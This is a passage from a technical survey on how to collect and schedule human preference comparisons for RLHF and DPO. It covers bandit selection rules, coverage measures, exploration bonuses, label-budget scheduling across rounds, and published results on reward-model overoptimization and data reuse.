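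A bandit algorithm has to request comparisons to find out whether people's answers have changed, whereas in RLHF, KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved and requires no labels.

One way to describe policy drift in bandit terms is to treat models, rather than responses, as the options. The current policy is then an option that changes with every update, and so does its chance of beating the reference policy. Old comparisons are out of date for estimating that win rate because they involved an earlier version of the policy. A reward model can still learn from them because it scores the text of a response, regardless of which version wrote it.

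The number of options is another obstacle. The rates in the table assume that a learner can try all $K$ options, but nobody could list all the possible responses to a single prompt. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that similar options have similar rewards. Its bound is proportional to $\gamma_T \sqrt{T}$, where $\gamma_T$ grows with the complexity of the reward function and takes the place of the number of options. This approach is much closer to how a reward model learns, although the result is for preferences that stay fixed.

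### When people's answers do change

Forgetting makes sense if the team rewrites its labeling guidelines, replaces its labelers, or runs long enough for tastes to shift. Non-stationary DPO, the method that Son and colleagues propose for such cases, divides the data into periods and multiplies the loss of each comparison by

$$\gamma^{\,T - t - 1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

where $t$ is the period in which someone judged it and $T$ is the current period. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison that is 20 periods older than the newest ones counts for 36% as much.

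Son and colleagues tested a sudden switch between simulated labelers by training Llama-2-7B on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 periods. When the switch came at period 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflected the new preferences, and ordinary DPO mostly learned the old ones. With a discount of 0.95 per period, that 20% carries about 65% of the total weight. On pairs labeled with the new preferences, the accuracy gap between discounted and ordinary DPO reached about 20 percentage points when the switch flipped nearly all labels.

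The gaps between methods were smaller when preferences drifted gradually. In one test, the labels moved from the opinions of US survey respondents to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method stayed above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that treated all periods alike. Adding the period to the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made little difference.

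Learning takes more data when preferences drift. Son and colleagues' bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Halving the standard bounds for fixed preferences, which shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, takes 4 times as many. Son and colleagues' bound also depends on choosing $\gamma$ to suit the amount of drift, which a team would rarely know in advance.

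The discounted method matched ordinary DPO when nothing drifted, but that result may not carry over to RLHF. Son and colleagues assigned comparisons to periods at random, so the recent ones were a fair sample of all of them. In RLHF, the recent comparisons cover what the policy writes now, and the early ones may be the only evidence about other kinds of response. Discounting also shrinks the effective sample size. If the team spread its 20,000 comparisons evenly over 100 periods, a discount of 0.95 would reduce it to about 7,700.

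The team can first check whether preferences have changed by asking people to judge some old pairs again. Some disagreement is normal. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found only 68% agreement. At that rate, repeating 200 pairs, or 1% of the budget, would estimate agreement with a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. Agreement between 50% and 59% would suggest a real change.

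When comparisons change because of a new guideline, the team knows the date of the change and probably which labels it affects. If the new guideline is to stop rewarding length, comparisons that were decided by length need new labels, but those in which one response contained a factual error don't, however old they are.

### Regret and a labeling budget measure different costs

Even with fixed preferences, regret is the wrong measure for most RLHF projects. It penalizes the learner for every poor response it displays. That suits a company that collects comparisons from its own users, who have to read whatever the system shows them. Liu and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which sometimes shows users two answers to choose between, both of which need to be good.

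Paid labelers, by contrast, cost the same whether the responses are excellent or terrible, and the team cares about how good the policy is after the budget runs out. The bandit literature studies this goal as best-arm identification. To find out whether people dislike a flattering answer, the team has to show someone a flattering answer. Doing so adds to regret, even though the information may be worth paying for. Regret also leaves out the cost of the labels themselves, except in variants where the learner can decline to ask for one.

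The conflict between low regret and informative comparisons is sharpest at the end of learning. A learner with low regret eventually compares the winner with itself. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) points out that this comparison provides no statistical information, so a team with 5,000 comparisons left would waste every one it used this way.

Wu and Liu's rule, double Thompson sampling, aims for this outcome. Thompson sampling means drawing a random guess from what the learner currently believes and acting as if the guess were true. For each pair of options, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the chance that one beats the other. If $a$ has beaten $b$ in 7 of 10 comparisons, for example, that distribution is centered near 67% and is still wide. The rule picks a pair in two stages:

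1. It rules out options that are very unlikely to be the winner, draws a random value for every pair's probability, and picks the option that beats the most others according to those values.
2. It draws new values for each option's chance of beating the first pick, and chooses the option with the highest value. It skips options that it already knows with confidence to be better than the first pick. The first pick can face itself, with its chance fixed at 50%.

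Early on, the random values vary a lot, so the rule tries many different pairs. As evidence accumulates, both stages settle on the winner. If there is a single Condorcet winner, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of $T$, slower than the square-root rates above, but the bound becomes very large when the options are closely matched. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, adds that regret also increases with the number of winners, because the rule keeps exploring all of them. This matters for RLHF because many prompts have several equally good answers. For language models, researchers usually adapt the rule by drawing two plausible reward functions and taking the best response under each.

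Pásztor and colleagues' MaxMinLCB rule uses cautious estimates instead of random ones. For each option, it computes a lower confidence bound (LCB) against every rival, which is the lowest win probability still plausible given the data. The first pick is the option whose lowest bound is highest, and the second is the rival that produces that bound.

Suppose response A beats B an estimated 60% of the time, give or take 15 points, and beats C an estimated 70% of the time, give or take 30. The lower bounds are 45% and 40%. If A is the first pick, the rule pairs it with C because that lower bound is smaller. C looks weaker than B, but its estimate is more uncertain. The rule therefore explores while the intervals are wide. Once they are narrow, both picks are the best response and regret stops growing.

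Pásztor and colleagues compared six selection rules over 2,000 steps using restaurant ratings from Yelp. MaxMinLCB had a total regret of 175, while a rule that always picks the most uncertain pair had 409, the highest of the six. The higher regret means that picking uncertain pairs gave users worse recommendations during learning. It doesn't show which rule learned more about people's preferences, which matters more when deciding how to spend a labeling budget.

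Liu and colleagues identify this mismatch in earlier language-model work that used double Thompson sampling but judged it by the quality of the resulting model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical consequence of the mismatch: both double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB tended to pair two strong responses, and data from these pairs trained worse models than data from random pairs did.

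## Choosing where the compared responses come from

A selection rule can pick only from the responses in its candidate pool. If the pool holds nothing the policy would write now or should learn to write, even a perfect rule wastes labels. Coverage-based selection therefore begins with choosing which model generates the responses.

### When the most informative questions miss the policy

Researchers who train simulated robots from comparisons ran into this problem early. Their agents store past behavior in a replay buffer, and a selection rule picks pairs of short clips from it for labeling. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong in a simple task. An agent has to cross a flat square to reach a goal, and a simulated labeler prefers the clip that stays closer to the goal. The agent gets eight comparisons in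 total.

Hu and colleagues tried random and disagreement-based selection from the buffer. Both rules typically chose clips from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited. The labels may have improved the reward model there, but the policy was about to use it elsewhere. This mismatch is called query-policy misalignment. The agent learned faster when clips were selected only from its most recent behavior.

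They also give a bound that explains why accuracy elsewhere helps so little. If the learned reward is wrong by $\epsilon$ on average over the situations the current policy visits, the policy's estimated long-run value is wrong by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 becomes a value error of at most 1. Mistakes about situations the policy never visits don't affect the bound. But the bound applies only to evaluating the current policy, and improving that policy may require knowing about behavior it doesn't yet show.

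The full method picks clips at random from the last few trajectories (ten on most tasks). It also draws half of each training batch from recent experience and cuts each labeled pair into 20 shorter ones. The table compares it with the standard method PEBBLE and with SURF, which adds labels that the reward model generates. Both PEBBLE and SURF use disagreement-based selection. The first four rows show average scores over five runs, and the last two show success rates.

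| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | Recent behavior, with the other two changes | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
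| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

The robot-arm differences are well within the variation between runs, which was about 40 points for success on the drawer task. On three of the walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues also added only the new selection rule to PEBBLE, and it still helped considerably. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, hoping to find better behavior, results got worse. The buffer contains high-reward behavior only by chance, so most of those labels were wasted.

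A language model can generate fresh responses with very little compute, so an RLHF team doesn't need to search a buffer of old ones. But the comparisons become misaligned with the current policy if the team buys all 20,000 before training, or lets a selection rule choose from every response generated since the first week.

### Measuring coverage

"Close to what the policy writes" is a loose criterion. A more exact one comes from Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They describe each response by a list of numerical features. Let $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of these features among policy $\pi$'s responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient of a target policy $\pi^*$ by a sampling policy $\pi$ is

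$$C_{\pi \to \pi^*} = \inf\{\, C > 0 : \mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot \mathbb{V}(\pi) \,\}$$

In words, it is the smallest $C$ for which the target policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampling policy's, along every combination of features. Variation matters because a comparison gives information only about features that differ between the two responses. For example, if neither response has headings, the label can't show whether the rater prefers them.

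Suppose headings are the only feature, and the ideal policy would use them in half its responses. The table shows the coefficient for different sampling policies, and how many pairs in a round of 5,000 would compare a response with headings to one without.

| Sampled responses with headings | Coverage coefficient | Useful pairs out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 | 10 |
| 1% | 25 | 99 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 900 |
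| 50% | 1 | 2,500 |

With many features, the worst-covered combination determines $C$.

### Why fresh responses can save so many labels

Kim and colleagues use this measure to compare two sources of responses. Let $C$ be the worst coefficient among all policies within a given distance $R$ of the target. If every response comes from the starting policy, getting the policy's parameters to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO, which draws each round's responses from the latest policy, takes about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons in total if every round exceeds a threshold of about $C$ comparisons. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and constants dropped, that is about 3,000 comparisons instead of 400,000.

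The figure of 3,000 is too flattering, because the full on-policy bound is the larger of two terms:

$$n_{\text{on}} \approx \max\left( \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon} \right)$$

In the worst case $C$ is about $e^R$, so $C = 1{,}000$ means $R \approx 6.9$, and the first term is about 19,000. The saving is then about 20-fold, which is still large but smaller than the 130-fold the simpler formula suggests. It arises because, with fixed data, poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed for precision. With fresh data, the team needs roughly the larger of the number required for coverage and the number required for precision.

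In the headings example, if the first round moves the policy from using headings in 0.1% of responses to 10%, the next 5,000 comparisons contain 900 useful pairs, compared with 10 in the first 5,000. The third round then starts with even better coverage.

The threshold matters because too small a first round can train the policy toward the wrong behavior. If people prefer headings 60% of the time, most of a set of ten useful labels will favor the response without headings about 17% of the time. The policy may then stop using headings, and later rounds will contain even fewer pairs that could correct the mistake.

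The proof needs the strong assumptions that the policies are linear softmax, the target policy is one of them, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A linear softmax policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of known features, then rescales them. These assumptions rule out a misspecified reward model, so the savings come entirely from more informative comparisons. Misspecification would be another reason to collect fresh labels.

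Kim and colleagues' experiments also favor on-policy responses, but they don't test whether using them saves labels. On Reddit summaries, five rounds of on-policy DPO kept improving the model, while five passes over the first round's data stalled or made it worse after the first pass. On general chat, three on-policy rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 45.4%, and three off-policy passes raised it to 41.3%. After one round, the on-policy run was at 39.8%, slightly behind the off-policy run. In both experiments the on-policy run received new labels every round, so the results don't show a team with a fixed budget how three rounds compare with buying the same total number of labels at once.

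### Designing the comparisons in advance

On-policy sampling takes time to improve coverage. Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that needs only two rounds. It uses G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that allocates measurements to make the least certain prediction as certain as possible. If the only feature were whether a response had headings, the design would include headings in half the responses, however rarely the reference policy wrote them.

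The sampler works as follows:

1. For each prompt, compute the G-optimal distribution over responses.
2. Apply the same criterion across prompts to decide how often to use each one.
3. Collect labels on a mixture, half from the current policy and half from the design, and update the policy with DPO.
4. Repeat step 3 once with the updated policy.

The designed half of the first round's comparisons makes the policy good enough to cover the target, and the second round refines it. The number of labels needed no longer depends on $C$ and instead grows with $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. The design depends only on the features, not on labels, so the team could send that half of the comparisons to its vendor before training begins.

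Step 1 is the obstacle for a language model because it has to consider every possible response to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving it prompt by prompt. A team could apply the criterion to, say, 50 generated responses per prompt, but these include only what some model already writes, so the coverage problem would partly return.

### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

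Sampling from the current policy is passive exploration: new kinds of response turn up only by chance. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail badly. In their example a prompt has just two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never writes the better one. Until it does, every comparison is between two copies of the worse response. With a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does, the policy is still well short of the best one after

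$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

comparisons, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. For $\beta = 0.01$ that is about 134,000, more than six times the example budget. For $\beta = 0.02$ it is only about 260, so the result matters only when the penalty is very weak.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

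Each comparison sets a response from the current policy against $\tilde{y}_i$, a response from the reference policy. Minimizing the extra term makes the reference policy's responses less likely, which shifts probability toward untried responses. Researchers call this optimism. Trying a new response either raises the reward or yields a label showing that the response is bad. The number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the candidate policies, so a poor reference policy increases that number much less.

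*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to prove the opposite. The learner fits a reward model and uses the optimal KL-regularized policy for that model, with no exploration bonus. One response in each pair comes from this policy and the other from the reference policy. Total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

The proof works because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can be from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. So the reference policy must produce, at least occasionally, any response that the best policy produces often. How often it must do so depends heavily on $\beta$, since the factor is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, and about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ for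 $\beta = 0.01$.

The same factor multiplies Wu and colleagues' regret bound, so the two theorems don't contradict each other. Wu and colleagues hold $\beta$ fixed and study how regret grows with the number of comparisons, while Xie and colleagues study what happens as $\beta$ shrinks and find that this factor grows very quickly. According to Kim and colleagues, standard implementations set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At those values, the greedy guarantee is too weak to give a useful bound for 20,000 comparisons. Greedy sampling did nearly as well as optimism in Wu and colleagues' simulations, but these don't show how it performs at small $\beta$. They used six responses and $\beta = 1$, where a response that the best policy writes often can't be rare under the reference policy.

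None of this shows that passive sampling fails in practice. Xie and colleagues chose a reference policy that rarely produces the good response, whereas developers fine-tune real reference policies on examples of good answers. For most everyday prompts, such a policy probably writes something good fairly often. A team can check this by generating 100 responses to each of a few dozen prompts and looking for any that are much better than usual. If the policy writes such a response 1% of the time, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

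Xie and colleagues found a small benefit from the bonus in their own experiment. After three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO won 29.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, against 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. They warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points.

### Exploration bonuses since 2025

A bonus can also cause the wrong pairs to be labeled. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows two ways this happens.

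The first problem affects VPO, an earlier method that draws both responses from the exploring policy. Suppose response A is the best and the learner is unsure how B and C compare with it. The bonus for uncertainty makes B and C more likely, so the learner keeps comparing them with each other and learns nothing about how either compares with A. With probability at least 16%, this continues for a number of steps exponential in the reward range divided by $\beta$.

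The second affects methods like XPO that compare each new response with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes a response worth 0, while two better responses are worth 8 and 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they beat the poor response 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. Telling those rates apart would take thousands of labels. If the two better responses are compared with each other, the response worth 10 wins 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels would usually be enough.

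Li and Yan solve this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and by measuring the bonus relative to the current policy too. The opponent then improves along with the learner. They prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons and does not depend exponentially on the reward range or $\beta$. The proof covers a setting with a fixed list of responses and no prompts, and they report no experiments.

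Other recent bonuses change what counts as worth exploring. POPO, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, rewards the policy for its estimated chance of beating the sampled opponent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add a measure of how little the past comparisons say about a pair. Let $\psi$ be the difference between the two responses' features, which they take from the language model's internal activations. Their method, DEPO, increases the estimated reward gap by an amount proportional to

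$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons. With one feature, $\lambda = 1$ and differences of size 1, this quantity is 1 before any comparisons and 0.1 after 99 of them. The bonus fades where the team already has labels and stays large where it doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues ran four methods for three rounds each on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model as the labeler. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code, labeling whichever program passed more tests as preferred.

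| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate judged by the labeler | Medium-difficulty coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 36.1 | 91.2% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 91.6% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 92.4% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 92.8% | 18.8% |

XPO again leads plain DPO by about 2 points on AlpacaEval 2, which makes it less likely that the gap in Xie and colleagues' experiment was pure chance. The gains are modest, though, and most of the improvement over the starting model, which scored 10.2, came without any bonus.

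### Choosing a source in practice

The current policy should supply most of the responses, because the reward model is about to score that policy's outputs and because the policy's coverage improves as it learns. Zhang and colleagues tested this choice directly. The final win rate was 92.5% when both responses came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference policy. Average reward differed more, at 0.21 and −2.63 respectively. They suggest that the reference policy's responses had become too easy to beat, as Li and Yan's second example would predict.

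Recent checkpoints are a reasonable second choice, and are sometimes unavoidable because the policy keeps training while a vendor labels a weekly batch. Li and Yan's argument even supports using the previous policy as the opponent. How old a checkpoint can be depends on how much the policy has changed since. Hu and colleagues found that keeping 50 past trajectories instead of 10 removed the benefit on one four-legged running task, though they also suspect that a very short history yields pairs too similar to be very informative.

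Other models can supply good responses that the policy rarely writes. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for fixed data then depends on the coverage of the model that generated the responses. A stronger model that uses headings half the time would have a coefficient of 1 in the example above. But its responses may differ from the policy's in ways unrelated to quality, and labels on those differences are of little use. Pairing them with the policy's own responses can also make the comparisons too easy, so two responses from the stronger model often make a better pair. Some teams build whole pools of responses from many models, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from the selection rule.

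Teams can draw exploratory samples from the policy by adding an exploration bonus, raising the sampling temperature or adding an instruction such as "use headings". These samples are worth collecting when the team suspects that a good kind of response is rare, or wants to find flaws in the reward model before the policy is trained to exploit them. A small share is enough to change coverage a lot. If the policy uses headings in 0.1% of its responses, a round of 5,000 on-policy pairs contains about 10 that compare a response with headings to one without. Replacing 500 of those pairs with pairs in which half the responses have headings raises the number to about 259, and the coverage coefficient falls from 250 to about 10.

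This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that sending 20% of queries to the old buffer hurt performance, because those queries covered behavior the agent had mostly abandoned. An exploratory share should go to responses that might be better than the current ones, and the team should stop requesting comparisons of a kind of response once people have clearly rejected it.

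## Dividing the budget across training

The policy's later responses don't exist until training is under way, so a team that wants comparisons of them has to hold back part of its budget. Buying comparisons in small, frequent batches keeps the labels close to the current policy, but the team has to wait for each batch and then train another reward model.

### Three schedules and their costs

The team could buy all 20,000 comparisons before training, buy 5,000 in each of four rounds, or buy 64 at a time, which takes 313 deliveries. The table assumes that the team retrains the reward model from scratch after each delivery, using everything collected so far, and that sending out the pairs and checking the labels adds a day per delivery to the labeling time.

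| Schedule | Comparisons processed in reward-model training | Days lost to deliveries | Labels on the reference policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before training | 20,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Four rounds of 5,000 | 50,000 | 4 | 25% |
| 313 batches of 64 | about 3.1 million | 313 | 0.3% |

If $n$ comparisons arrive in $R$ equal batches and the reward model is retrained on all the data so far after each one, training processes $n(R+1)/2$ comparisons in total. Four batches therefore require 2.5 times as much reward-model training as one, which is manageable for most teams, but 313 batches require 157 times as much. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) avoids this extra training by slightly updating the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 comparisons, though its labeler was a program that answered immediately.

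People label slowly, but they can label a large batch in parallel, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At three minutes a pair, 25 people finish 5,000 pairs in ten hours. They would finish 64 pairs in under ten minutes and then wait for the next batch.

The policy can keep training while people work, but then the labels describe a policy that has already moved on. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) has a simple formula for the age of training data that a model generates for itself, and it works for labels too. If the team sends out new pairs every $m$ days and labels come back $n$ days later, the labels in use on day $\ell$ have an age of

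$$(\ell \bmod m) + n$$

With a seven-day turnaround and new pairs sent every ten days, the labels are between 7 and 16 days old, or 11.5 on average. Sending pairs every day lowers the average to 7. That is only a 39% reduction for ten times as many deliveries, because no label can be less than seven days old when it arrives.

A team can also freeze the policy until the labels arrive. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proposes an algorithm whose average regret still shrinks toward zero under this arrangement, provided the batch size stays below the order of $\sqrt{T}$. For $T = 20{,}000$ comparisons, that limit is about 141, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers the worst case, so rounds of 5,000 may still work in practice.

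### How much a second round adds

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) held the number of comparisons fixed and varied how often they were collected. The experiments trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 10,000 comparisons per task, half the example budget, with a reward model as both labeler and judge. The method is DPO, except that training pulls the policy toward the version that generated the latest responses for comparison, instead of always toward the starting model. If all the labels are collected before training, the two methods are identical. The table shows win rates against human-written reference answers.

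| When labels arrived | Model the policy stays close to | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before training | Starting model | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| In two collections | Latest labeled version | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| At every training step | Starting model | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| At every training step | Latest labeled version | 89.5% | 93.5% |

Just one extra collection achieved about half of the gain from labeling at every step (8.2 of 17.5 points on summaries and 6.9 of 11.3 on helpfulness). Not all of the gain comes from fresher labels. On summaries, labeling at every step added only 5 points while the policy stayed tied to the starting model, and moving the reference point added another 12. Ackermann and colleagues also found that moving the reference point helped summaries a lot, without any new labels.

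Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test with real people in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came mostly from models that had not been through RLHF. The other was an even mix of that kind of data, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from policies that had been through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix.

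This is better evidence than any simulation for spreading labels over several policies, but it probably overstates the benefit for a team with a fixed budget. The RLHF policies that wrote the last third were trained using comparisons outside the mixture, so a team with only 44,000 labels would have had weaker policies to sample from.

### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tracked overoptimization across four rounds of training. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions from the public AlpacaFarm dataset, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labeled the pairs of answers. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

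The trained models were tiny, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million, or 160 million in some runs, in the reward models. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so policies could drift hundreds of nats from the reference policy, which made overoptimization easy to see.

In the first round, the simulated labeler's score fell sharply once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, and it eventually turned negative. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the reference policy kept positive scores at similar distances. The gap between the reward model's score and the labeler's narrowed each round but never closed, and gains leveled off after the third round.

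There is no run in which all 4,000 comparisons came from the reference policy, so the experiment cannot show whether four rounds beat one large purchase. But it does allow a comparison between equal amounts of fresh and old data. One configuration trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons. Its fourth reward model had no more training data than the first, yet it led to much better policies at high KL divergence. (Wolf and colleagues ran this configuration with four seeds.)

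The flattening after three rounds may not occur in larger models, because a reward model with 70 million parameters may have run out of capacity. In theory, further rounds may not converge at all. Wolf and colleagues describe a stable reward model as one that would not change if the team trained a policy against it, labeled that policy's responses and retrained the reward model. Repeated rounds provably approach such a model if, among other conditions, a small change to the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. PPO generally breaks this condition, because a small change in the scores can give a very different response the highest score.

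### Keep the old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to train the reward model in each round: on all the comparisons so far, on only the latest 1,000, or on a sample of 1,000 spread over all rounds. Using all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and the mixed sample did slightly better than the latest data alone. The advantage of using everything probably comes mostly from quantity, since by the fourth round that reward model had four times as much data as the others. But the team has already paid for the older labels, so discarding them saves only computation.

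When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of the four rounds' models did not work as well as training on the pooled data. At 160 million parameters, averaging the scores came close, as did using the lowest of the four scores.

Meta has kept old comparisons through several generations of models. For *Llama 2* (2023), it collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new tuning iteration, it gathered labels on the latest models' responses to keep the reward model accurate. It also kept public comparisons of other models' responses in the training data and saw no harm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which the reward model learned from all available comparisons, while DPO used only the latest batches. One likely reason is that DPO changes the policy's probabilities for the exact responses in the data,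 so it benefits less from responses the policy no longer gives.

*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's 2026 account of its social chatbot, has the most detailed recent evidence. The table gives the accuracy of successive 70-billion-parameter reward models on four batches of comparisons from 2024. Each model was trained on every batch up to the date in the left column.

| Newest training batch | 23 Sept. batch | 18 Oct. batch | 18 Nov. batch | 29 Dec. batch |
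|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every reward model did poorly on the next batch, which was only four to six weeks newer than its training data. Adding that batch to the training data fixed the problem and lowered accuracy on older batches by at most about a percentage point. In live conversations, where annotators chatted with the bot themselves, accuracy on the next batch was only 50% to 55%.

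But policy drift cannot be the whole explanation, because the September model was about as accurate on December's comparisons as on October's. Drift alone should have made it less accurate on December's. The batches may also have differed in their prompts, characters or annotators, and training on a new batch adapts the reward model to all of these at once.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build better reward models, also collects labels in rounds, even though no policy is changing. In each round, it searches for unlabeled pairs that resemble the ones the current reward model got wrong. This would be impossible if all the labels were collected in advance.

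### Restart the policy or continue from the last one

Wolf and colleagues found that starting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable choice, and that continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score from the simulated labeler did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

They also tried starting between the two, by mixing the weights of the previous round's initial and final policies:

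$$\theta_k^{\text{init}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

With $\eta = 1$ the policy continues from where it left off, and with $\eta = 0$ it returns to the previous starting point. Mixing improved the average score steadily and worked better with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Prolonged training makes a policy's responses less varied, so it may no longer produce the better responses that a corrected reward model would favor.

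Restarting from the reference policy also works well with pooled data. The restarted policy produces the early kinds of response again before it reaches the later ones, so the first round's comparisons become relevant again.

Ackermann and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since they kept training the same policy and it improved. The difference may be how far each policy had gone wrong before the reward model changed. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, which is close to a worst case. Restarting requires a full policy-training run per round, so a team with a large model might prefer to continue from an earlier checkpoint, saved before people's judgments and the reward model's scores diverged.

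*Llama 2* reports a related problem with discarding old data, though the data were training examples for the policy and not comparisons. Its third RLHF version learned only from the second version's best responses and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this.

### Label early or late?

Early labels influence every later round, and the first round has to be large enough to cover the responses that matter. Late labels describe the policy the team will release, and they cover the high-scoring responses where reward models tend to be least reliable.

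Late comparisons are also harder, because the responses are closer in quality. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the early models, 70% on those from the best-of-several stage, and 67% on those from RLHF policies.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested the timing directly in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. They compared a constant number of queries per session with a schedule that decreased roughly as $T/(T+t)$ and one that increased roughly as $(T+t)/T$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is a fixed length. If $T$ were the length of the example project, four evenly spaced rounds would contain:

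| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Decreasing | 7,000 | 5,300 | 4,200 | 3,500 |
| Increasing | 3,300 | 4,400 | 5,600 | 6,700 |

On most tasks, neither alternative did much better than the constant schedule over ten runs per task. This is weak evidence about language models, because the simulated labeler never made a mistake, so late comparisons were no noisier than early ones. Still, it suggests that modest shifts of the budget between rounds matter little. Some newer methods continue to collect more feedback at the start. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which uses ratings instead of comparisons, collects feedback often at first and less often later.

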